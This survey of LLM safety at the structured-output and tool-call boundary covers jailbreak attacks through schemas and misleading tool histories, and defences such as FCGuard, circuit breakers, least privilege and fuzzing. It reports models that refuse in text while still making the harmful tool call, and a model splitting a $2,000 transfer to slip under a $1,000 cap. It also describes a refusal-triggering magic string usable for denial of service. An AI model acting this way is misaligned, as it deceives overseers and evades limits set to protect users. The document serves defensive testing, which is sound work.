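FCGuard, a prototype by Liu and colleagues, is a system prompt that uses the target model as its own guard. It tells the model to work out the user's intent from the messages, conversation history, tool definitions, schemas, arguments and tool results before it acts. The prompt also describes several common disguises, such as a false claim of authority or a harmful task presented as a test, and tells the model to refuse immediately if it finds one.

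Liu and colleagues tested this defence against their own attack, in which the client submits a misleading history of tool calls, and against the 2024 attack by Wu and colleagues. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Misleading history: no defence | Misleading history: FCGuard | 2024 attack: no defence | 2024 attack: FCGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 0% | 26% | 0% |
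| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 20% | 84% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84% | 90% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 86% | 88% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 92% | 98% | 44% |

FCGuard works well on three models and poorly on the other three. A model that can't detect the attack won't refuse it, even if the system prompt contains instructions for detecting it.

Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the misleading-history attack succeeded 82% of the time when a general safety reminder in the system prompt asked the model to check whether the user's prompt was harmful. It succeeded 96% of the time with a separate classifier screening the input, and 96% with replies limited to 512 tokens. With all three measures and a low temperature, it succeeded 78% of the time. FCGuard and the reminder are both system prompt instructions, but FCGuard directs the model to the tool definitions and the history, where this attack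 puts its content. That probably explains much of the difference in their results, although FCGuard also describes the disguise that the attack uses.

FCGuard adds a substantial number of false refusals. Liu and colleagues gave two of the models 176 legitimate tasks that look sensitive. GPT-5.4 refused 18 (10.2%) without FCGuard and 40 (22.7%) with it. On 258 simple everyday function calls, its refusals rose from none to 5.4%. GPT-4o's refusals of the sensitive-looking tasks rose from none to 7.4%, a poor result for a defence that still let 84% of the attacks through. Liu and colleagues didn't test attacks rewritten to get around FCGuard.

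### Circuit breakers

The circuit-breaker method trains a model so that, when its activations begin to take on a pattern associated with harmful output, they shift to a different pattern and the harmful text becomes incoherent. Because this happens inside the model, it doesn't matter whether the request came from the prompt or the schema. Under an enforced schema, however, the model can't stop early as it can in ordinary chat, so it has to continue with degraded text until the object is complete.

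Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with a published version that has circuit breakers, on 50 AdvBench requests:

| Attack | Ordinary model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only jailbreak | 82% | 6% |
| Fixed value in the schema | 84% | 32% |
| Both together | 94% | 78% |

Circuit breakers stopped most of the attacks that used only the prompt or only the schema, but few of the combined ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the two routes as independent. If they were independent in the statistical sense, the chance that at least one of them succeeds would be

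$$1 - (1 - 0.06)(1 - 0.32) \approx 0.36$$

The measured 78% is more than twice that, so the two attacks must strengthen each other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt keeps the harmful pattern from forming, so the circuit breaker never trips, and the schema then commits the model to a detailed answer. They didn't measure the activations, so this is a hypothesis.

They also claim that circuit breakers don't reduce the usefulness of structured output, because the share of schema-valid replies with and without them matches within 2 percentage points. Their own results contradict the figure:

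| Difficulty of the schema | Ordinary model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 84% | 84% |
| Easy | 76% | 74% |
| Medium | 84% | 84% |
| Hard | 48% | 54% |

On hard schemas, circuit breakers do better by 6 points, which is three of the 50 schemas in each row. Over all 200 schemas, the totals are 146 and 148 valid replies, so there is no sign that circuit breakers reduce the number of valid replies.

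But validity is a weak test of usefulness here, because XGrammar enforced the format. A model that wrote nonsense into every string field could score just as well. A better test would check the content, as Chavan did for small models. It would also include harmless requests on sensitive subjects, where a circuit breaker is most likely to activate by mistake.

### A refusal token that no grammar can mask

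If the mask prevents the model from refusing, a direct fix is to exempt refusals from the mask. Zhang and colleagues outline this defence but haven't built or tested it. The provider would add a special token meaning "I refuse" to the vocabulary, and the grammar engine would allow it at every step, whatever the schema.

Let *p<sub>r</sub>* be the probability that the model gives to this token and *Z* the total probability of the tokens that the grammar allows. After masking, the probability of a refusal is

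$$\tilde p(\text{refuse}) = \frac{p_r}{p_r + Z}$$

The special token is of little use unless the model has been trained to refuse with it. In the earlier example of the insult function, the model assigned a probability of 0.95 to refusing and 0.05 to the allowed tokens. If training moves all of the 0.95 to the special token, a refusal is as likely with the grammar as without it. If the model still puts nearly all of it on "I" and "Sorry" and only 0.001 on the special token, the mask removes those words and the chance of a refusal falls to about 2%.

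The model must also be able to use the refusal token partway through its output, because a fixed value can put the harmful request in the middle of an object. Qi and colleagues found that models seldom refuse once they have begun a harmful answer. The token also can't help where the format itself makes the model less inclined to refuse, as multiple-choice questions seem to do.

The application would no longer be guaranteed output that fits the schema, because the model could refuse partway through a reply. The program would have to check for a refusal before parsing or acting on any field. If the refusal arrived after `{"status": "ok", "reply": "We`, the program would have to discard that fragment, which a repair library would otherwise turn into a valid reply with the status "ok". It would also have to limit retries and record the refusal as a separate outcome.

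Programs that check OpenAI's `refusal` field or Anthropic's stop reason already do some of this. The provider could also discard the fragment and return only the status.

Zhang and colleagues mention a milder version in which a token flags unsafe output without ending it. The provider would strip the flag before the application parses the object, so the format stays intact and the provider decides what to do. They would combine the flag with a record of where each token came from. A provider could then see that a harmful question was a fixed value in the client's schema, which an output guard can't detect from the text alone.

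Defences in the grammar engine depend on who runs it. Anyone running an open model on their own machine can edit the engine and mask the refusal token like any other token. Only defences in the weights are left then, which is why Zhang, Lu and Li chose training.

### Checks on meaning

The defences so far reduce how often a model produces harmful output. The application developer can also limit what such output does. SubQ's guide tells developers to validate the parsed object in the application. Many of the most useful rules don't fit in any schema because they depend on the shop's own data:

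```python
def check_refund(record, sender):
    order = orders.get(record["order"])
    if order is None or order.customer != sender:
        return "reject"
    if not 0 < record["refund"] <= order.price_paid:
        return "reject"
    if record["refund"] > 100 or record["needs_review"]:
        return "ask a person"
    return "pay"
```

The first check stops a customer who has persuaded the model to refund someone else's order. It works only if `sender` comes from the shop's login system, because a name the model copied from the email could be false. The second check stops an invented amount larger than the price. The third sends the truncated refund of £125 from the earlier example to a person, who can compare it with the £1,250 in the email.

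These rules are predictable and take little computation, and an attacker can't get past them with persuasive wording. They can't catch problems that can't be checked against the shop's data, such as a believable false claim for £80 or an insult in a free-text reply.

### Least privilege and confirmation

Least privilege means giving each tool only the access its task requires. The phone shop's `get_address` function can take no argument and return the logged-in user's address, rather than accept any customer's name. A stranger who persuades the model to call it then learns only his own address. The call is harmless even when the model refuses in its text but makes the call anyway, as GPT-5.2 often did in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests.

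The same principle applies when the model reads text from outside. An assistant that summarises customers' emails doesn't need `send_voucher`, so the shop can run it without that tool. An instruction hidden in an email then can't make the assistant send a voucher. If the shop also wants to offer vouchers, a second step can do so based on the shop's own records. This takes more development work, and the assistant can do less in one step.

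Limits need to cover sequences of calls. The simulated bank of Yu and colleagues capped each transfer at $1,000, and when the bank allowed violations, a model sent $2,000 in two parts. For transfers *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on within a day, the bank should also enforce

$$\sum_i a_i \le 1{,}000$$

This rule blocks the second transfer regardless of why the model made it. It would also block two legitimate payments of $600, so the bank has to choose a total that its customers will accept.

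The application has to enforce tool permissions and its own rules outside the model's control. Otherwise, the model may ignore a rule that exists only in the system prompt, or grant itself a permission it should not have.

The application can ask a person to confirm actions that are hard to undo. The confirmation should show the actual function and arguments, formatted by ordinary code rather than summarised by the model, because the model's text can differ from its call, as it sometimes did with GPT-5.2.

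Confirmation takes time and attention. A clerk who approves 300 refunds a day will soon stop reading the requests, so the shop should require confirmation only in a few cases, such as refunds above £100. Confirmation by the user gives no protection when the user is the attacker, so someone at the shop has to decide instead.

### Limits on schema compilation

An operator who accepts schemas from strangers also has to protect the grammar engine. Updating the software removes known flaws. To reduce the damage from flaws not yet discovered, the operator can cap the size and nesting depth of a schema, the time and memory used to compile it, the number of new schemas per client, and the size of the cache. If schemas are compiled in a separate process, a crash or hang affects only one client's request and the server keeps running.

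Commercial providers already reject some schemas for their size or depth. In *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer complained that he got a 400 error for exceeding the maximum nesting depth and couldn't find the limits documented. *Measuring Maximum Depth and Object Properties in Structured Outputs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a limit of 100 properties and five levels of nesting, which OpenAI may have changed since. The developer who posted it complained that he couldn't tell how to count the levels.

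Many applications can avoid the problem by keeping their few schemas in their own code and never building one from a customer's text.

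## How output-boundary robustness is tested

A developer tests the output boundary by sending requests through the same interface the application uses and checking what the receiving program gets. It is not enough to read the model's chat replies or check that the JSON parses.

### A test in five steps

The phone shop could test its assistant as follows:

1. Write down what the program accepts. For a refund record, this means the schema, the rules outside the schema (such as the limit set by the price paid) and the program's response to every status that the API can return.
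2. List the interface modes that the application uses or falls back on, such as chat, JSON in the prompt, an enforced schema, automatic tool choice and forced calls. Streaming is a separate mode, because it runs different code.
3. Choose three groups of requests. Benign requests have known correct answers. Borderline ones look harmful but are legitimate, such as filing a complaint that quotes an insult. Harmful ones ask for something that the assistant should decline.
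4. Run every request in every mode with the same wording, system prompt and model version as far as possible. Save the raw reply, the status and the parsed object.
5. Score format and content separately. A validator can check the format. Content needs a list of correct answers for the benign requests and a judgement of harm for the others.

The system prompt can matter as much as the mode. When Gupta and colleagues used a neutral system prompt, Gemma-3-27B made unsafe tool calls for 25% of the harmful requests that it had refused in chat. With a prompt that stressed safety, the share was 3%. For Qwen3-14B, the share fell only from 63% to 39%. Test results obtained with one system prompt may therefore not hold for a system deployed with another.

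Ordinary code can score many tool calls without a language-model judge. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 rules that check a call's name and arguments. If a call needs approval, one kind of rule flags it when its `approval_ticket` is missing, empty or filled with a phrase like "skip_approval". The phone shop could write a similar rule to flag any `get_address` call that names someone other than the logged-in customer.

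A safety score from chat can't replace these runs, because chat doesn't involve the mask, the forced call or the parser. Chat scores may also rank models incorrectly. Qwen3-14B refused about as often as Llama-3.1-70B in chat but did much worse with tools.

### Six measures

The schema-valid rate *V* and the correct-value rate *C* describe how well the system does its ordinary job:

$$V = \frac{\text{valid objects}}{\text{replies} - \text{refusals}} \qquad C = \frac{\text{benign requests with every value correct}}{\text{benign requests}}$$

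*V* excludes refusals because a refusal may be the right response. *C* counts every benign request in the denominator, so a model can't raise its score by answering only the easy ones.

The attack success rate (ASR) and the refusal-call divergence *D<sub>m</sub>* describe harm:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful completions}}{\text{harmful requests}} \qquad D_m = \frac{|R \cap U_m|}{|R|}$$

Gupta and colleagues measured the gap *D<sub>m</sub>*, where *R* is the set of harmful requests that the model refused in chat and *U<sub>m</sub>* is the set for which it made a harmful call in mode *m*. The formula also works for an enforced schema if *U<sub>m</sub>* is the set of requests for which the model produced a harmful object. Because *D<sub>m</sub>* compares separate runs, a tester should also count replies that contain both a refusal and a forbidden call.

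The false-refusal rate *F* and server survival *S* show whether the service remains usable:

$$F = \frac{\text{legitimate requests refused}}{\text{legitimate requests}} \qquad S = \frac{\text{inputs after which the server still answers}}{\text{inputs}}$$

Legitimate requests include borderline ones. To measure whether the API survives each input, the tester follows it with a simple request that has a known answer and a time limit. Without this check, a crash might show up only as a network error in the next test.

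### 300 requests in three modes

Suppose the phone shop writes 150 benign, 50 borderline and 100 harmful requests and runs all 300 in three modes. All the numbers below are invented.

| Measure | Chat | Enforced schema | Automatic tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid rate | – | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 223 of 234 (95.3%) |
| Correct-value rate | – | 138 of 150 (92.0%) | 132 of 150 (88.0%) |
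| ASR | 10 of 100 (10%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Divergence from chat refusals | – | 27 of 90 (30.0%) | 32 of 90 (35.6%) |
| False refusals | 10 of 200 (5%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Server survival | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |

With the schema, the model refused 20 requests, and three of the other replies hit the length limit. With tools, it refused 66 requests, answered nine in prose when the program needed a tool call, and made two malformed calls.

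In chat, the model refused 90% of harmful requests. A chat-only test would have missed the harmful objects and calls that the model produced for about a third of the requests it had refused. The enforced schema had the fewest false refusals, but this doesn't indicate better judgement, because the model refused fewer requests of every kind in that mode. Divergence under the schema and under tools differed by only five requests, which could easily be chance.

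The server never crashed, but this doesn't prove that its crash rate is zero. If each request crashes the server with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of no crash in 300 requests is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

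So the crash rate could be almost 1%, or about 100 crashes a day for a shop that receives 10,000 emails. When an event never occurs in testing, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. If none of the 100 harmful requests had succeeded, the ASR could still have been as high as about 3%.

The three modes share the same requests, so their 900 trials aren't independent. Rewordings of one request aren't independent either. Gupta and colleagues used 384 harmful requests per mode but calculated their margins of error more cautiously, by treating the requests as 128 groups of related prompts.

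The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. All the requests in the schema column used the same schema, so the grammar engine probably compiled it once and took it from the cache 299 times. The column therefore provides almost no evidence about how the server handles a new schema.

### JSONSchemaBench

JSONSchemaBench tests grammar engines on many schemas instead of many requests. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas in ten groups. Five groups come from public code on GitHub, sorted by size from "trivial" (fewer than 10 fields) to "ultra" (more than 500). The others contain function signatures, settings for the server-management system Kubernetes, event records for the analytics company Snowplow, the Washington Post's content formats, and schemas from the JSON Schema Store, a public catalogue. The researchers removed duplicates and broken schemas, and left the trivial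 and ultra groups out of their experiments. The typical function signature has 21 fields, and the largest schema in the catalogue has 108,292.

The benchmark distinguishes several kinds of coverage. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the model's output then passes an independent validator. True coverage would require the engine to allow exactly the outputs that the schema allows, which no finite test can confirm. The compliance rate measures how far a developer can rely on an engine once it has accepted a schema:

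$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{\text{empirical coverage}}{\text{declared coverage}}$$

The table compares results for function signatures and for the hard GitHub schemas, which have 100 to 500 fields.

| System | Function signatures: accepted | Function signatures: valid output | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
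| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | – |

For function signatures, enforcement raised the share of valid output by at most six percentage points. On the hard schemas, Guidance tripled the share, while Outlines did worse than no enforcement. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to generate the output, but Outlines sometimes needed up to ten minutes for common features such as `enum`, so its 3% result depends partly on the time limit.

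The open engines all ran with a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so the results aren't fully comparable. Each schema got only one reply, at temperature zero, and Geng and colleagues note that more samples might reveal more violations. A few published compliance rates don't match the coverage figures beside them. For Outlines on easy GitHub schemas, the stated rate is 83%, but the coverage figures give 69% (59% divided by 86%).

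### The JSON Schema Test Suite

A model may produce valid output even if the engine enforces nothing, so a weak engine can still have high empirical coverage. To test the engines alone, Geng and colleagues used the JSON Schema Test Suite, which the maintainers of JSON Schema wrote for validators. Each test case has a schema and several JSON values marked as valid or invalid. For example, a schema might allow at most three phones, with a list of three marked valid and a list of four marked invalid.

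Geng and colleagues split each test value into tokens and fed them to the engine one at a time, as if a model had chosen them. An engine passes a case if it allows every valid value and blocks every invalid one. It is over-constrained if it blocks a valid value and under-constrained if it allows an invalid one. The suite has 45 categories of cases, and the researchers used 43 of them. The table gives the number of categories in which each engine failed at least once.

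| Type of failure | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error while compiling | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Over-constrained | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Under-constrained | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar rarely rejected a schema but often failed to enforce all of it. Guidance passed every case in 13 categories, XGrammar and llama.cpp in one each, and Outlines in none. These results are for versions from late 2024, and the benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's own repository, so an independent rerun with current versions would be useful.

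### Speed and task accuracy in JSONSchemaBench

Geng and colleagues measured the time to compile a schema, the time until the first token and the time for each later token. They compared speeds only on schemas that all the engines could process, because an engine that can handle only short, simple schemas would otherwise look fast on average.

On the medium GitHub schemas, Llama-3.1-8B took a median of 16.7 milliseconds per token without enforcement, 7.6 with Guidance, 29.1 with llama.cpp and 46.6 with Outlines. Outlines also needed 8 seconds to compile a schema. Guidance was faster than no enforcement because it skips the model whenever the grammar leaves only one continuation, such as a field name, and it filled in about 31% of tokens this way. XGrammar ran on different serving software, where it compiled a schema in 0.2 seconds but took 65.5 milliseconds per token, compared with 44.2 for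 Guidance.

The third part tested accuracy on three simple reasoning tasks, with one JSON field for the reasoning and one for the answer. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 80.1% without enforcement to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. The gains on the other two tasks ranged from zero to 3.3 percentage points. These tasks test whether enforcement hurts simple reasoning, but not whether a model fills a large record with the right values.

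### Later benchmarks

No revised edition of JSONSchemaBench seems to have appeared since January 2025. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) still used the same 9,558 schemas in February to study how they translate into grammars. JSONSchemaBench doesn't check whether the values in the output are correct, and newer work has mostly added that check. For example, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), from April, scores the accuracy of each value as well as compliance with the schema.

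In June, *STAGE* (2026) measured schema validity and value accuracy for Qwen3-4B, which had to turn source texts into JSON. XGrammar raised the share of schema-valid output from 92.1% to 95.2% but lowered the accuracy of the values from 69.1% to 66.9%. These figures exclude the 53 of the 851 test schemas that XGrammar couldn't compile. Counting those 53 as failures would reduce the schema-valid rate with XGrammar to 89.3%.

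*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (March 2026) shows that the result can also depend on whether the tester scores the first attempt or the final result. Averaged over all the models, enforced JSON scored slightly lower than plain JSON on the first attempt in three of four tasks (87.6% against 90.0% for invoices). In the final results, it scored higher in all four (95.2% against 90.0% for invoices). Enforcing JSON helped weaker models most and often lowered the first-attempt scores of strong reasoning models.

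### Fuzzing schemas and parsers

JSONSchemaBench contains schemas that people wrote for real purposes, so few of them were designed to break an engine. Fuzzing fills this gap by feeding software many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzing needs no model, because the tester can send schemas directly to the grammar engine and made-up replies directly to the parser.

A fuzzer usually starts with examples of three kinds:

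| Kind | Schema for the engine | Reply for the parser |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The refund schema | `{"order": "A17", "refund": 1250, "needs_review": true}` |
| Near-valid | The same schema with `number` misspelt as `numbr` | The same record with `"1250"` as a string |
| Oversized | The same schema with a list of 50,000 allowed order numbers | The same record with an order number a million characters long |

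It then mutates them by deleting a bracket, repeating a field, changing a type or adding a level of nesting. Truncation is particularly easy to test. The valid record has 54 characters, so cutting it short gives 53 truncated records, and a strict parser must reject all of them. A program with automatic repair will probably accept some, including the one that ends in `125`.

Many fuzzers are coverage-guided. They record which parts of the program each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code and mutate those further. This lets them find faults several steps deep that random changes alone would rarely reach.

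The test loop for the shop's parser can be short:

```python
for text in mutations(saved_replies):
    a = run(validator, text, seconds=2)
    b = run(shop_parser, text, seconds=2)
    if a.crashed or b.crashed or a.timed_out or b.timed_out:
        save("failure", text)
    elif a.value != b.value:
        save("disagreement", text)
```

Here `run` starts each program in a separate process so that a crash doesn't stop the test. The last check looks for disagreement between two programs that read the same text. If a reply contains `{"refund": 10, "refund": 1000}`, some parsers keep the first value and others the last, so a validator could approve a refund of £10 while the payment code sends £1,000. Programs can also disagree about long numbers. Python reads 9007199254740993 exactly, but JavaScript normally rounds it to 9007199254740992, which would send money to the wrong account if this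 were an account number.

*Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) notes that JSON Schema doesn't specify where whitespace may appear, so different grammar engines can produce different outputs from the same schema. Testers should therefore compare parsed values instead of raw text, or harmless whitespace differences will cause false alarms.

The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends fuzzing schemas in continuous integration, where tests run automatically after every code change. It also recommends measuring valid@1 and valid@*k*, the shares of requests that get a valid reply on the first try and within *k* tries. The flaws already found in vLLM and XGrammar make good regression tests, which check that old faults haven't returned.

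### Fuzzing the tools behind the boundary

A tool can do damage without crashing. If the phone shop has a tool that reads files in its `reviews` folder and someone gets it to open `../prices`, the tool returns the price list and reports success. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss this.

Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*, built a fuzzer for such cases and published it in October. It tests MCP servers, programs that offer tools to models through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. ToFu works in four stages:

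1. It reads the tool's description and schema. Two arguments may both be strings, but the description shows that one is a file path and the other a web address.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, chooses suitable checks from a fixed set and writes the first test inputs.
3. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes the arguments for 60 seconds per tool but keeps every call valid under the schema.
4. Code written in advance decides whether the tool broke a rule. Where possible, it records the files, programs and network addresses that the tool used. Otherwise, it checks whether the tool accepted an input that it should have rejected.

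ToFu tests the tools directly, without trying to get a model to write a hostile argument. Ananto and colleagues treat every argument as untrusted because an attacker may be able to choose it. In six agent frameworks, they found that text the user had asked the model to repeat could be executed as a tool call.

ToFu tested 273 servers and flagged 508 candidate bugs. Manual review removed 103 that weren't real vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers. The most common type, with 115 cases, was returning hostile text without escaping it. Another 64 bugs let a tool reach files outside its folder, and 58 let an attacker insert false entries into a log.

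About 43% of the servers had at least one confirmed bug, but this doesn't measure how many an attacker could seriously harm, because more than two thirds of the bugs concern unescaped output or logs, and their effect depends on which program later displays that text. The sample is also selective, since many of the 482 servers that Ananto and colleagues had prepared dropped out because they needed passwords or outside services or crashed on startup.

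ToolFuzz, an earlier tool, looks for a different problem than ToFu does. It has a language model write user requests from a tool's documentation, runs an agent on them and reports errors and wrong answers. On the same 273 servers, it flagged 92, of which ToFu had flagged 56. Its reported false-alarm rate for wrong answers is 46%. ToFu's rate was lower, even though it used clear rules instead of a language model to judge the results, but about 20% of all its candidates were false alarms, so a person still has to check them.

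### Triggering a refusal on purpose

Developers also need to test how an application handles refusals, including those that arrive partway through a reply. Harmful test requests are awkward to write, and the model may not refuse them the same way each time. In September 2025, Anthropic's guide to streaming refusals included a test string that made the API refuse any prompt containing it.

Attackers could also use the string. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* explains that anyone who could place it in a document, support ticket or tool result could disable an application until someone removed the text from the conversation history. According to Frichette, the string had stopped working by May 2026, and Anthropic's current guide no longer offers one.

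A developer can still replace the API with a stand-in program that sends prepared replies. For the phone shop, one reply might contain half a refund record followed by the status `refusal`. This tests the shop's code the same way every time, though it can't show whether the real API still behaves as expected.

The prepared replies should cover all three forms of refusal that Anthropic lists. A safety filter ends the reply with `stop_reason: refusal`, a failed input check returns an error with code 400, and a model that declines in its own words returns ordinary text. If a filter stops one request in a batch, the API lists that request as succeeded, so a test that counts only errors would miss the refusal.

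Anthropic also says that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger a refusal in its "cyber" category. A company that sells security software should therefore include many of its customers' real tasks in the borderline requests.

### Errors in judges and answer keys

The effect of judge errors depends on how common harm is. Suppose a judge wrongly marks a share *f* of harmless replies as harmful and misses a share *m* of harmful ones. If it marks a share *q* of all replies as harmful, the best estimate of the true share *p* is

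$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - f - m}$$

If a judge with *f* = 5% and *m* = 10% gives an ASR of 40%, the true figure is about 41%, because the errors almost cancel out. If it gives 6%, the true figure is about 1.2%. Even a fairly good judge is therefore unreliable for comparing two safe systems. The tester also has to estimate *f* and *m* from human labels in the mode being tested, because a judge that works well on chat may do worse on code or tool arguments.

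Gupta and colleagues compared the refusal labels of two judges, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 538 examples and found 97.4% agreement. This suggests that the labels are consistent, but they could still be inaccurate, because both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes. Rules written in code can also be wrong. The rules Gupta and colleagues used flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the runs with benign requests, depending on the model.

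Tests that check whether values are correct need a different comparison for each type of field. When Chavan compared strings exactly, the scoring program marked "TechCorp Inc" as wrong because the expected answer, "TechCorp Inc.", ended with a period. Ignoring capitalization, spaces and some punctuation removed 10 false failures and left 13 real ones. The same rule could hide errors in prices, because 4.98 and 498 match once the decimal point is removed.

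The expected answers in a test set can be wrong too. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) left out one sample from an existing JSON test set because its expected answer was a copy of the schema.

### Repeated runs and changing services

A model that draws its tokens at random can refuse a request once and comply the next time. If it produces harmful output on 5% of attempts, an attacker who can try 20 times succeeds with probability

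$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A report should give both the rate per attempt and the rate within a stated number of attempts. Averaging three runs, as Zhang, Lu and Li did, makes the rate per attempt more precise but doesn't show what a persistent attacker could achieve. Repeating a request at temperature zero gives little new information, because the replies will be nearly identical.

Providers can change a service without renaming the model. Fan attributed the sudden drop in Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores to such a change. The tester should record the date, the exact model version and all settings, and regularly rerun a small fixed set of requests. If the scores on this set change while the application stays the same, the provider has probably changed the service.

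A fallback model can also distort a test. The documentation for Inspect, a test framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how to set Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Claude Fable 5, so that Opus 4.8 answers if a safety filter stops Fable 5. This makes sense when the live system has the same fallback. In a test of Fable 5 alone, the tester should turn the fallback off, because otherwise the score will reflect a mixture of two models.

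### Simulated tools and harmful test material

Tests with simulated tools are safe and easy to repeat, but they count calls that a real system might have blocked. They also leave out what the model would have done after receiving a real result. Gupta and colleagues recommend that future tests execute the calls and cover several steps.

The phone shop could do this with a copy of its live system, filled with invented customers. The copy should have the same permission checks but no live passwords, no way to pay anyone and no internet access. Ananto and colleagues took a similar precaution with ToFu by running each fuzzer in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it couldn't change the main file system.

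Tests of format and parsing can use harmless requests, but tests of refusal need some realistic harmful ones. A successful harmful request produces harmful text, so the tester should restrict access to the results and keep them out of ordinary logs. If reviewers need only the score, the tester can delete the text after checking the judge's labels.

### Reading a developer's system card

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. Gupta and colleagues say that safety evaluations of tool-using models still focus mainly on refusals in text. An application developer should therefore check which interface a refusal rate in a system card describes. Four details matter most:

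- whether the model had tools or an enforced schema during the test
- whether a forbidden call counted as a failure when the text contained a refusal
- whether safety filters and fallback models were on
- how many attempts the testers made per request

If the card omits these details, the phone shop can't tell which column of its own results the published rate corresponds to, and has to run the test itself.
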